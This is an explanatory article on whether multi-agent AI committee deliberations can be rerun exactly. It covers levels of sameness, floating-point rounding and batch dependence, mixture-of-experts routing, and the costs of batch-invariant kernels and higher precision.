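# Reproducibility of multi-agent AI deliberations

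## What would it mean to run a multi-agent deliberation again exactly?

A multi-agent AI deliberation is a run in which several AI agents exchange messages over a number of rounds and end with a joint decision. Each agent is usually a large language model, a program that continues text, with a set of instructions and sometimes tools such as a search engine or a database. The fixed group of agents taking part is called the committee. Developers use committees for planning, review, coding and policy advice, mostly because they hope several agents will catch mistakes that one would miss.

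After a committee makes an important recommendation, someone will want to run the deliberation again, such as an engineer looking for a fault, a researcher who doubts the result, or an auditor who has to check how the committee reached its decision. "Run it again" can mean several different requests, and a system can satisfy one while completely failing another.

### How a language model produces text

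A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. The model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software uses the logits to choose one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position. This loop repeats a hundred or so times to produce a paragraph.

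Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. The alternative is sampling, which first turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Suppose the only tokens are "repair", "replace" and "close", with logits of 18, 17 and 16. At T = 1 their probabilities are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. At T = 0.5 they are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, which is why engineers also call greedy decoding "temperature zero". Greedy text tends to be dull and repetitive, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, and most language models sample instead.

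Sampling needs random numbers, which a computer generates by a fixed rule from a starting value, the seed. In the example at T = 1, a draw of 0.70 lands just beyond the 66.5 percent that belong to "repair" and so gives "replace". A rerun with the same seed will draw 0.70 again if the generator has reached the same position in its sequence. Seed and position together make up the sampler state. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that a different order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers even when the seed is the same.

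Greedy decoding, which should remove chance, does not make a model's answers fully repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial model services still give varying answers at temperature zero because of how the hardware rounds numbers and groups requests.

### How agents form a committee

The agents communicate through a transcript, the ordered record of all messages. When an agent's turn comes, the software copies the transcript, or a recent part of it, into the agent's prompt. The model generates a message, and the software appends it to the transcript, where it becomes part of the other agents' input.

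Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied fairly typical committees in which five agents discuss a policy question with three options for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent receives the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions and a window of earlier arguments (15 by default). The agent returns free text and one structured line, from which a small program called a parser extracts the agent's preferences over the three options.

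In a smaller, invented example, a committee of three agents advises a town on whether to repair an old bridge (A), replace it (B) or close it (C). Agents 1, 2 and 3 speak in that order for three rounds, nine messages in all, and then each casts one vote. The majority decides. Agent 2 can also query a database of construction prices. In the original run, Agent 1 argues for repair. Agent 2 looks up the cost of a repair in round 1, gets the answer "4 million", and also supports repair. Agent 3 keeps arguing for replacement. The votes are A, A, B, so the committee recommends repair.

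### One step as a function

One agent's turn can be written as a function:

S′ = F(W, H, M, R, U, E)

S′ is the state of the deliberation after the turn. It consists of a longer transcript, a memory that may have changed, and an updated sampler state. S′ depends on six inputs.

- W is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A committee of different models has a W for each.
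- H is the transcript so far, along with the agent's instructions.
- M is the agent's private memory, if it has one: notes or stored documents that never appear in the transcript. An agent that learns rewrites M, or even W, as it goes along.
- R is the sampler state. Greedy decoding ignores it.
- U is whatever the tools answer during the turn. For Agent 2 in round 1, that is "4 million".
- E is the way the machine executes the computation: the type of chip, the software versions, the order in which the chip adds numbers up, the other requests that it happens to process at the same moment.

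Unlike the others, E matters only because computers round. In exact arithmetic, the weights and the text would determine every logit, but in practice E determines where the rounding occurs.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of description to define a deterministic inference engine (an inference engine is the software that runs a trained model). The paper treats the choice of a token as a function of the logits and the sampler state, with no other source of chance. An engine is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state receive bitwise identical logits at each output position that both requests reach, regardless of other traffic on the machine. The function then no longer depends on the part of E that changes from moment to moment. It still depends on the rest of E, because the definition holds the weights, the number formats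 and the platform fixed.

Re-execution means running the models again from the same starting state. If all six inputs match the original run's at the first turn, S′ matches too, and the second turn starts from the same transcript, memory and sampler state. The same reasoning applies to each later turn, through all nine messages and the vote. The result is exact replay, which is re-execution that yields the same transcript, token for token. Exact replay is so demanding because a single deviation in Agent 2's first message gives every later turn a different H.

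After the first turn, H, M and R will repeat automatically as long as everything else does. Someone must either hold W, U and E fixed or record them and supply them again. Weights are easy to hold fixed if one has a copy, but most tool answers are not. Next month the price database may return 4.3 million, and a rerun that queries the live database would then test something different from a rerun that uses the old answer. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) asks researchers to state which kind of rerun they are doing in every replay experiment.

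E has many components. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, describes the record needed to have any chance of getting identical tokens from even one model. It includes the exact revision of the model and of its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the raw bytes of the prompt, the versions of the engine, drivers and numerical libraries, the type and number of graphics processors, the number formats, the state and history of the cache, the order of requests, the other requests processed at the same time, the decoding settings and the random-number state. Verma considers all of this necessary but possibly not sufficient, since some operation in the chain may itself be nondeterministic. A committee needs such a record for each agent, plus the speaking order, the memories and the tool outputs. A customer of a commercial model service can see very little of E.

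### Four levels of sameness

Exact replay requires identical tokens, but there is also a stricter standard and several looser ones. The table lists four levels from strictest to loosest, with reruns of the bridge committee that show how the levels differ.

| Level | What must match | A rerun that passes at this level and fails at every stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Every bit of every logit | (No stricter level; the rerun is identical throughout.) |
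| Tokens | Every token in the transcript | At one position "repair" gets a logit of 17.875 where it had 18. "Replace" still has 17, so greedy decoding picks the same word. |
| Actions | Every tool call with its inputs, and every vote, in order | Agent 1 writes "costly" where it had written "expensive". Agent 2 sends the same query and the votes are again A, A, B. |
| Decision | The option that the committee chooses | Agent 2 never queries the database and votes for replacement, while Agent 3 switches to repair. The votes are A, B, A, and repair still wins. |

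A rerun in which Agent 2 votes for replacement and nobody else moves ends A, B, B. It fails at all four levels.

Under these definitions, a match at one level guarantees a match at every looser level if the two runs also have the same sampler state and parser. Otherwise, identical logits can give different tokens because the random draw differs, or identical text can be parsed into different actions.

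The guarantee no longer holds when a log records less than the full action. Khatchadourian compared repeated runs of financial agents by their final decisions and by the names of the tools they called, leaving out the inputs to those tools. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled faulty data records, all three trials reached the same decision in 84 percent of 50 cases, but they called the same tools in the same order in 26 percent. When another model triaged compliance alerts, there were three cases where the tool sequence was the same in every trial but the decision changed.

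One of the faulty records, a trade with a negative price, shows why the gap matters. All three trials ended in "quarantine", but only the first included a call to escalate the case to a human, which a comparison of decisions alone would miss. Khatchadourian's software also entered "quarantine" by default when the parser could not find a valid decision in the output. The logs do not separate these entries from real answers, so some of the 84 percent agreement may come from this default.

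Comparing only which tools an agent calls can also overstate its consistency, because two runs can use the same lookup for different customers. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Average agreement was 0.87 on which tools the agents called and in what order, but only 0.69 on the inputs they passed to those tools.

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) took a five-agent committee that replayed exactly, disturbed the computation inside the model so that one agent's text changed, and let the deliberation run to the end. The text stayed different in all 15 runs. In four of them a preference or the decision also changed, and in three the committee reached a different final decision. They selected these runs because the disturbance had already taken effect, so the results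 don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. They do show that a committee's decision can stay the same when its text changes at the token level, but that it can also change.

### Repeatability, distributional agreement and stability

The levels specify how closely two runs must match, but most of the confusion is about which runs to compare, which the levels don't specify.

A particular run is repeatable if starting again from the same state leads to the same result at the chosen level. Exact replay is repeatability at the token level.

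Distributional agreement concerns sets of new runs. Suppose the bridge committee samples at T = 1, and 100 runs recommend repair 70 times, replacement 25 times and closure 5 times. A month later, another 100 runs split 68, 27 and 5. The committee behaves as it did before, although quite possibly no two of the 200 transcripts are alike. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) likewise treats the output of a single model that labels texts as a distribution, with each run being one draw from it.

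A deliberation is stable if small changes to the input that should not matter, such as writing "ageing bridge" instead of "old bridge" in the briefing, leave its decision unchanged.

None of these guarantees the others. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim built a committee with greedy decoding on a single graphics processor and got identical output from every exact rerun. But when they reworded the scenario without changing its facts, numbers or options, the final recommendation often changed, so the committee was perfectly repeatable but had poor stability. A committee can also be stable without being repeatable. If it uses sampling and nobody recorded the seed, a given run can't be repeated, but its 70–25–5 split may hardly move when someone rewords the briefing. Stability then has to refer to the split or the most frequent decision, because two single runs can differ by chance.

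The vocabulary in the literature is not much help. The Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" when another team gets the same measurement with the same system, and "replicability" when another team gets it with a different system. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) adopts these definitions and finds that reruns of studies on commercial models fit neither, partly because the models change in the meantime. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "consistency" for repeated runs under identical conditions and "robustness" for performance under altered ones. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that the field should stop treating bitwise identity as its default goal and aim for stable distributions and stable meaning, though they grant that bitwise identity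 is very valuable for debugging, for regression tests (checks that an update has broken nothing) and for certain scientific audits.

Someone debugging the bridge committee needs repeatability at the token level at least. If the parser fails in round 3 only after a certain phrase appears in round 1, a rerun without that phrase won't reproduce the failure. A researcher who wants to claim that such committees favour repair needs distributional agreement, because a single transcript is only one sample, however exactly it replays.

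It is harder to say what an auditor needs to reproduce. Verma groups forensic audits with bug hunting as tasks that need identical tokens, which is right if the auditor is checking whether this system really produced this transcript. Shimao and colleagues want auditors to test rewordings too, because a coherent transcript may come from a committee that would have decided otherwise on a slightly different briefing. An auditor may well have to check both. The system's actions matter too, since compliance rules often govern what it did on the way to its decision, and Rabanser and colleagues note that varying action sequences make such audits harder.

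Sometimes an auditor can read what the agents did and check the arithmetic, but cannot make the agents do the same thing again. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, provides raw logs from which anyone can recompute every reported figure, byte for byte. But even a model running on the developers' own machines returned different actions for identical requests at temperature zero.

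## Why can the same prompt give different text at temperature zero?

Under greedy decoding, two runs of the same prompt can diverge only if their logits differ. If the weights are the same, that difference must come from E, the way the machine carries out the arithmetic. Rounding usually shifts a logit only slightly, but the top two candidates for the next token sometimes have logits so close that a slight shift can change which one is chosen.

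### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. A machine that kept three significant digits could store 1000 (1.00 × 10³) and 1010 (1.01 × 10³) but nothing in between, so it would have to round after almost every addition.

Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits computes the logit of "repair" as the sum 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4. (Real logits are much smaller, but round numbers make the effect easier to see.) If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1000. If it adds the fours first, it gets 16 without rounding, and then 1000 + 16 = 1016, which it rounds to 1020.

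If the rival token "replace" has a logit of 1010, it beats "repair" by 10 in the first order and loses by 10 in the second. Both orders use the same weights and prompt, and neither involves random sampling.

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results. All of them were within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero, which shows the size of the problem more realistically than the sum above.

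The number format determines how coarse the rounding is. Language models mostly use the three formats in this table. Each has one bit for the sign, some for the exponent, and the rest for the significant digits (the mantissa).

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Decimal digits, roughly | Step between neighbouring numbers from 16 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 2.4 | 0.125 |
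| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.0156 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 7.2 | 0.0000019 |

BF16 covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32 in half the memory, but is less precise. The drop in "repair" from 18 to 17.875 in the rerun of the bridge committee was exactly one BF16 step.

Yuan and colleagues give another sum whose result can depend on the order of addition. In BF16, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 comes to about 1.008 if the machine adds the two small numbers first, and to 1 if it adds 0.0016 and 1 first. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

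### How the order comes to change

A language model computes its logits largely by multiplying matrices, and each number in a matrix product is a sum, often of thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) multiplies matrices with kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on many processor cores at once. The way a kernel divides a sum among the cores determines the order of addition.

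To sum 100 numbers in parallel, each of 100 cores can take one number and add it to a shared total as soon as the core is ready, using an operation called an atomic add. The hardware guarantees that every number enters the total, but the order depends on which core finishes first, so the same kernel can round differently each time it runs.

A split reduction avoids the race. Five cores each add up 20 of the numbers, and a last step combines the five subtotals in a fixed order. The total is the same on every run, but it may differ from the total a single core would get by adding all 100 numbers in a row, because rounding happens at different points.

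Whether a library splits a sum often depends on how much other work there is. Servers process requests in batches to make better use of the GPU. With a large batch, every core can compute whole sums from different requests, so none need splitting. With a small batch, many cores would otherwise sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores.

Tile size has a similar effect. Modern GPUs have special units that multiply blocks of numbers, called tiles, in one instruction. An instruction for tiles of length 256 wastes most of its work if the batch has only 32 rows, so the library switches to an instruction for smaller tiles, which may add the numbers in a different order. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the fastest kernels for a single request usually don't use these units at all. The order of additions for the same agent's message can therefore depend on the size of its batch.

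### Thread timing or server load?

The popular explanation for varying answers at temperature zero is that GPUs run thousands of threads at once and add their results in the order the threads finish, which is unpredictable. Because each addition is rounded, a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Thinking Machines Lab quotes several versions of this explanation, one of which also appears word for word in the paper by Yuan and colleagues.

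In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab replied that the account is incomplete. It first showed that a short program can multiply the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and get identical bits every time, even though the GPU is rounding and running many threads. Thread timing would matter only if the computation used atomic adds, and a typical forward pass (one run of the model from text to logits) contains none. Library developers have mostly replaced them with methods like the split reduction, which lose little speed.

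A second program multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. In exact arithmetic, the other rows would not change the result. The largest difference between the two results was 1,669.25, which is large partly because the sums contain products as large as a million. Running the program again on the same machine gives the same difference.

A server that receives the same requests in the same batches will normally return the same bits. But batch size depends on the server's load, which a user can neither see nor control. Agent 1's request might share the machine with three others at night and with sixty at noon. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the same thing happens on ordinary processors and on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

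Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, separated the two explanations more carefully. They ran each text alone twice, then in a batch. The second solo run never changed the model's preferred token in any valid experiment. In a model with half a billion weights, going from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed the preferred token at 62 of 32,640 positions. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, apparently because the library uses the same order of addition for all three. The result seems to switch between a few fixed outcomes rather than vary randomly.

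The same measurements show that a brief test can make a system look perfectly repeatable when it isn't. With texts 512 tokens long, batch size had no effect. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 32 had no effect either, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the two leading logits at more than half of all positions. On Apple's graphics software, the same operation gave identical bits whatever the batch size, so rounding doesn't make batch dependence unavoidable. These are mostly measurements of small models reading text, not writing it, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large services.

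The phrase "nondeterministic hardware" is therefore misleading. A chip usually gives the same result when it gets the same work, but the work varies. Two types of GPU can give different answers, though each will usually repeat its own. The phrase does fit kernels with atomic adds, which are still common in training. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, likewise distinguishes a pass that is deterministic for a given batch from one whose result doesn't depend on the batch. Replaying a committee is easier than it would be if chips behaved at random, because one can control the batch or use batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result in any batch.

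The literature has largely accepted this explanation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites the lack of batch invariance as the main source of variation at temperature zero and notes that serving software has begun to adopt the new batch-invariant kernels. Requests from other users are not the only cause, however. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines what happens when the server reuses earlier work, using requests sent one at a time so that no others could interfere.

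Many servers store the intermediate results for text they have already processed in a prefix cache. When a new prompt begins with the same text, they compute only the rest, which can also change how the additions are grouped. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel processes earlier text in blocks of 32 tokens, so 128 tokens take four blocks. If 80 of those tokens come from the cache and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the first part and two for the second, and the sums round differently. This probably happens often in committees, because every turn resends much of the same transcript. A rerun on a freshly started server begins with an empty cache, so its sums can round differently from the original run's even if nobody else is using the machine.

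Software choices that stay fixed during a run can matter just as much when someone repeats the run elsewhere. Verma changed only the attention backend within one inference engine. This backend is the set of kernels the model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. The text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

### From a rounding difference to a different word

Most rounding differences don't change the text. Whether one does depends on the token margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. Suppose rounding moves no logit by more than ε. In the worst case, the highest logit drops by ε and the second-highest rises by ε, so the top token stays the same as long as the margin exceeds 2ε. If "repair" has a logit of 18 and "replace" has 17, at least one of the two logits would have to move by half a point, or four BF16 steps, before greedy decoding could switch to "replace".

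Yuan and colleagues show a position where the most likely token differed between two BF16 runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. The first run's lead of almost six percentage points corresponds to a logit difference of ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125, which is only one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

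Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often batch size alone changes the token. They compared each text with a deterministic reference run and counted only positions up to the first difference, since after that the two runs are continuing different texts. Across five models and three benchmarks, the token changed at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of positions. In four of the models, the reference token was always among the batched run's top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, the reference token was outside the top 50 in about a tenth of cases, which a small rounding error at a near-tie does not easily explain.

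Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found an even sharper pattern in FP16. All 62 changes occurred in the 4.3 percent of positions where the margin was below 0.05. Switching to BF16 made the smallest disturbance eight times as large, as expected from its three fewer mantissa bits. In a comparison of formats on one GPU, 320 tokens changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

A small chance of change at each token can make exact replay of a whole transcript unlikely. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems was 0.48 percent. If every token position carried that risk, a 100-token message would stay the same after a change of batch size about 62 percent of the time. The bridge committee's nine messages, at 100 tokens each, would all stay the same about 1.3 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the risk differs a great deal between positions.

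Studies disagree about whether errors grow before the first changed token. Yuan and colleagues write that small errors accumulate as the model generates text. Chu and colleagues found no such accumulation in the stored intermediate values. The values differed slightly from the reference from the start, but the difference stayed level until the first changed token, then jumped by a factor of 12 to 82, depending on the model and the type of value. This finding seems more reliable because Chu and colleagues measured the values directly and included one of the reasoning models that Yuan and colleagues used. Long texts are more likely to change mainly because they contain more near-ties.

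Rounding also affects sampled text. At a temperature of 1, moving a token's logit by a small amount d changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. One BF16 step of 0.125 shifts a probability of 50 percent by about three percentage points, but a probability of 99 percent by only about 0.1 points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports this pattern in measurements across several GPUs, models and batch sizes, with negligible effects for probabilities near 0 and 1 and significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. If the random number used for sampling falls in the range that the shift reassigns from one token to another, the same number will select a different token.

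### One thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, and this is typical of a near-tie, where the model has two acceptable ways to continue.

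Most of the variety must have come after that first split, at further near-ties. The eight answers that split off can account for at most eight of the 80 different texts, so at least 72 arose among the 992 answers that had Queens at that point.

When the team switched to its batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is stronger evidence for its diagnosis than the earlier variation, because the switch removed only the suspected cause. However, the test used one prompt and one model. The count of 80 different answers would presumably change with server traffic, answer length and the number of near-ties in the subject matter.

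### Does the variation affect accuracy?

A biography is no worse for naming the city instead of the borough, but Yuan and colleagues examined tasks with right and wrong answers. They ran four models with seven or eight billion weights on five benchmarks, using greedy decoding. Their 12 configurations combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

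The table gives their results for AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. The length columns give the standard deviation of the token count, computed for each problem and then averaged.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
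|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. They could generate up to 32,768 tokens per problem, compared with 2,048 for the other two, which gave them many more chances to reach a near-tie between candidate tokens. The probabilities of their top candidates were also often very close.

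The largest figure, which the paper's summary describes as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation, though readers could take it for the gap between the best and worst configurations. For 12 results, a standard deviation of 9.15 means that gap is at least 17.5 points.

However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.33 points, so a gap of at least 17.5 points means that the best configuration solved at least six more problems than the worst. That is a large difference for a change of equipment, but it comes from only a handful of problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 1.12 in FP16. One of the reasoning models even did worse in FP16 than in BF16 on AIME'24, so that set is too small to rank the two formats precisely.

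The texts give firmer evidence because every problem counts, whether or not its answer changes. For the DeepSeek-Qwen model on MATH500, the 12 configurations did not all produce the same text on 99.6 percent of problems in BF16 and 86 percent in FP16. For FP32, the paper's main text gives 2.2 percent and its appendix gives 5.8 percent. The first difference came after an average of 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32. Almost every text changed, but overall accuracy on the larger benchmark moved by about a point, because a different token often leads to the same answer through different steps.

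Yuan and colleagues call FP32 nearly perfect, which is fair for accuracy but less so for reproducing exact text. In FP32, the DeepSeek-Llama model still gave differing texts on 30 percent of the hardest programming problems. A committee that needs identical transcripts across different machines could not rely on FP32 alone.

None of these runs tests the popular explanation about threads. The 12 configurations deliberately use different GPUs, GPU counts and batch sizes, each of which can change the order of addition in a way that repeats on every run.

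### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called the router. For each token, the router gives every expert a score, selects the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. This lets developers build a very large model without running all of it for every token.

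Expert selection is another place where a tiny difference can have an abrupt effect. If k is four and the fourth and fifth experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them, sending the token through a different part of the model. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this a discontinuous change in the computation, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, notes that it can happen independently at every layer and for every token.

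*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often two engines running the same model choose different experts. The model had 24 layers with experts and chose four experts in each. On average, the engines chose different sets in 3.69 layers per token, and they agreed in all 24 layers for only 8 percent of tokens. The standard deviation of the difference between their logits rose from 0.24 when no layers disagreed to 0.46 when seven or more did. This is a correlation, and larger rounding differences could cause both the routing disagreements and the larger logit differences. Two engines also differ more than two batches on the same engine, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of ordinary server load.

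Splitting a model into more, smaller experts seems to make its routing harder to repeat without making its output less stable. In *MoE Pretraining* (2026), the share of near-tied routing decisions early in training rose from 2.7 percent with 8 experts to 23.3 percent with 64. Yet the outputs of the models with more experts didn't drift further apart, apparently because many small experts are largely interchangeable. The experiments concern training under different hardware layouts, so the results may not apply to a finished model.

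*From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) tests how the order of addition affects the text DeepSeek-V4-Flash generates. The model uses six routed experts per token, whose outputs can be added in 720 orders. Zhu froze the model at a single layer, changed only this order, and let greedy decoding continue. Under one way of rounding the sum, the 720 orders led to ten different continuations.

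With another rounding scheme, the order of six additions in one layer changed the meaning of the text that followed a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend called yesterday". The orders fell into 360 groups, and all orders within a group must give the same result. The text went on to mention layoffs in 202 groups, hiring in 113, and something else in 45. But Zhu forced these orders on the model, running on an ordinary processor, and states that the results don't show how often real servers produce such orders. With one of the study's four rounding schemes, order made no difference to routes or text in any of 192 runs.

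In all these cases, the other requests in a batch affect the output only through rounding, but some routing schemes create a more direct dependence. In *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) point out that when experts have limited capacity and a group contains tokens from different inputs, those tokens compete for places in the experts. The model is then deterministic for a whole batch but not for each input in it.

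In Token Choice, the common scheme, the router picks the best experts for each token, and a capacity limit caps how many tokens each expert may process. With t tokens in the group, n experts and k choices per token, the average load is tk/n tokens per expert, and engineers set the cap at some multiple of this. For 64 tokens, eight experts and one choice per token, a multiple of 1 allows eight tokens per expert. Suppose Agent 1's token is the eighth routed to expert 5, so the expert processes it. In the next batch, eight tokens from other users are routed there first, which fills the expert's capacity, and Agent 1's token continues without that expert's contribution.

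The rule for dropping tokens also matters. He, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Capacity-Aware Inference* that if the software drops whichever tokens come last, shuffling the texts within a batch can change the result. Dropping the tokens with the lowest scores removes this dependence on order, but the result still depends on which other texts are in the batch, because a token's rank depends on the other tokens' scores.

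In Expert Choice, each expert selects the tokens that score highest for it, instead of each token selecting its experts. Tokens therefore compete for experts, and requests processed in the same group depend on one another. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) points out that Expert Choice also lets later tokens in a text influence the routing of earlier ones, which is awkward for a model that writes from left to right. That study uses dropless routing, a form of Token Choice that drops no tokens. In exact arithmetic, a token's experts under dropless routing would not depend on other requests.

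He and colleagues report that existing models often run dropless when they generate text. The 1,000-completion test fits this, since Qwen3-235B gave identical answers once the kernels were batch-invariant, with no sign that tokens were competing for places. But dropless routing is slower because the whole layer waits for its busiest expert, and in one model, OLMoE, that expert received more than seven times the average load. He and colleagues therefore propose bringing back capacity limits, and report that OLMoE's expert layers ran 30 percent faster with a 0.9 percent loss in performance. If a provider applied such limits across requests, a committee's messages would still depend on other users even with FP32 or batch-invariant kernels, because tokens would compete for places even without rounding.

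## Can inference be made bitwise repeatable, and at what cost?

If the model, the type of chip and the software stay fixed, engineers can make a model's logits identical to the last bit no matter how busy the server is. The slowdown ranges from about 2 percent to more than fourfold, depending on the method and on how many of the server's requests need repeatable answers. Getting identical logits on different types of GPU is harder, and the best-established results so far cover only part of the computation.

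### Batch-invariant kernels

A sum always rounds the same way if the machine adds the same terms in the same order. Most operations in a language model handle each number separately, so the order of addition doesn't affect them. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that add many numbers together: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which requires the sum of their squares. A kernel can give each token's list to one core, which adds up the squares from start to finish. If there are more tokens than cores, each core works through several lists in turn, and the order of addition within each list stays the same. If there are fewer, an ordinary kernel splits the sums across cores so that none sit idle. The batch-invariant kernel leaves the spare cores idle, which loses little time because a small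 batch finishes quickly anyway.

In Thinking Machines Lab's matrix multiplication kernels, each core computes one rectangular tile of the result and completes all the sums in that tile itself. The lab compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size, so that the tile size and hardware instruction also stay fixed. It puts the loss at about 20 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's own library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss for the same kernels on one of the multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B, where they peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's library. The loss depends heavily on the matrix and the GPU because the kernels never split long sums and don't use some features of newer chips.

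Attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, is the hardest of the three. For every earlier token, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the KV cache. Attention for a new token is a weighted sum over all the stored values, so the sum has more terms as the transcript grows. An agent writing its answer needs this sum for only one new token at a time, but a single core would take too long over a long transcript, so the kernel has to split the sum across cores.

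Ordinary kernels choose how many pieces to split the stored tokens into based on the load. With 1,000 stored tokens, a kernel might use four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two of 500 on a busy one, and the totals can round differently. Thinking Machines Lab used a fixed piece size instead. With pieces of 256 tokens, 1,000 tokens split into three full pieces and one of 232, whatever the load. The software also writes new keys and values into the cache before the kernel starts, so old and new tokens form one sequence and the boundaries between pieces don't depend on how much text was already in the cache.

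The first timings used Qwen3-8B on one GPU, with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The inference engine vLLM took 26 seconds in its default mode. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, about 1.6 times the default. Both deterministic versions were prototypes that Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into speeding up.

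vLLM and SGLang, another widely used engine, have since added deterministic modes built on such kernels. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second when all the requests were waiting at the start. On a live server receiving 12 requests a second, the median time to complete a request rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, report losses of up to 74 percent for vLLM's mode with three much larger models.

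Much of this loss comes from using one kernel for every situation, which repeatability doesn't strictly require. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 switches between two attention kernels. One processes each sequence on a single core, and the other spreads it over several cores when the GPU would otherwise be partly idle. Both add numbers in the same order, so they return the same bits, but engineers have to design such pairs by hand.

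### Higher precision

Higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller but doesn't fix the order of addition. Running a model in FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. LayerCast does all the arithmetic in FP32 but uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

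With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 percent of one reasoning model's answers to the MATH500 problems differed between hardware configurations, compared with nearly all of them in BF16.

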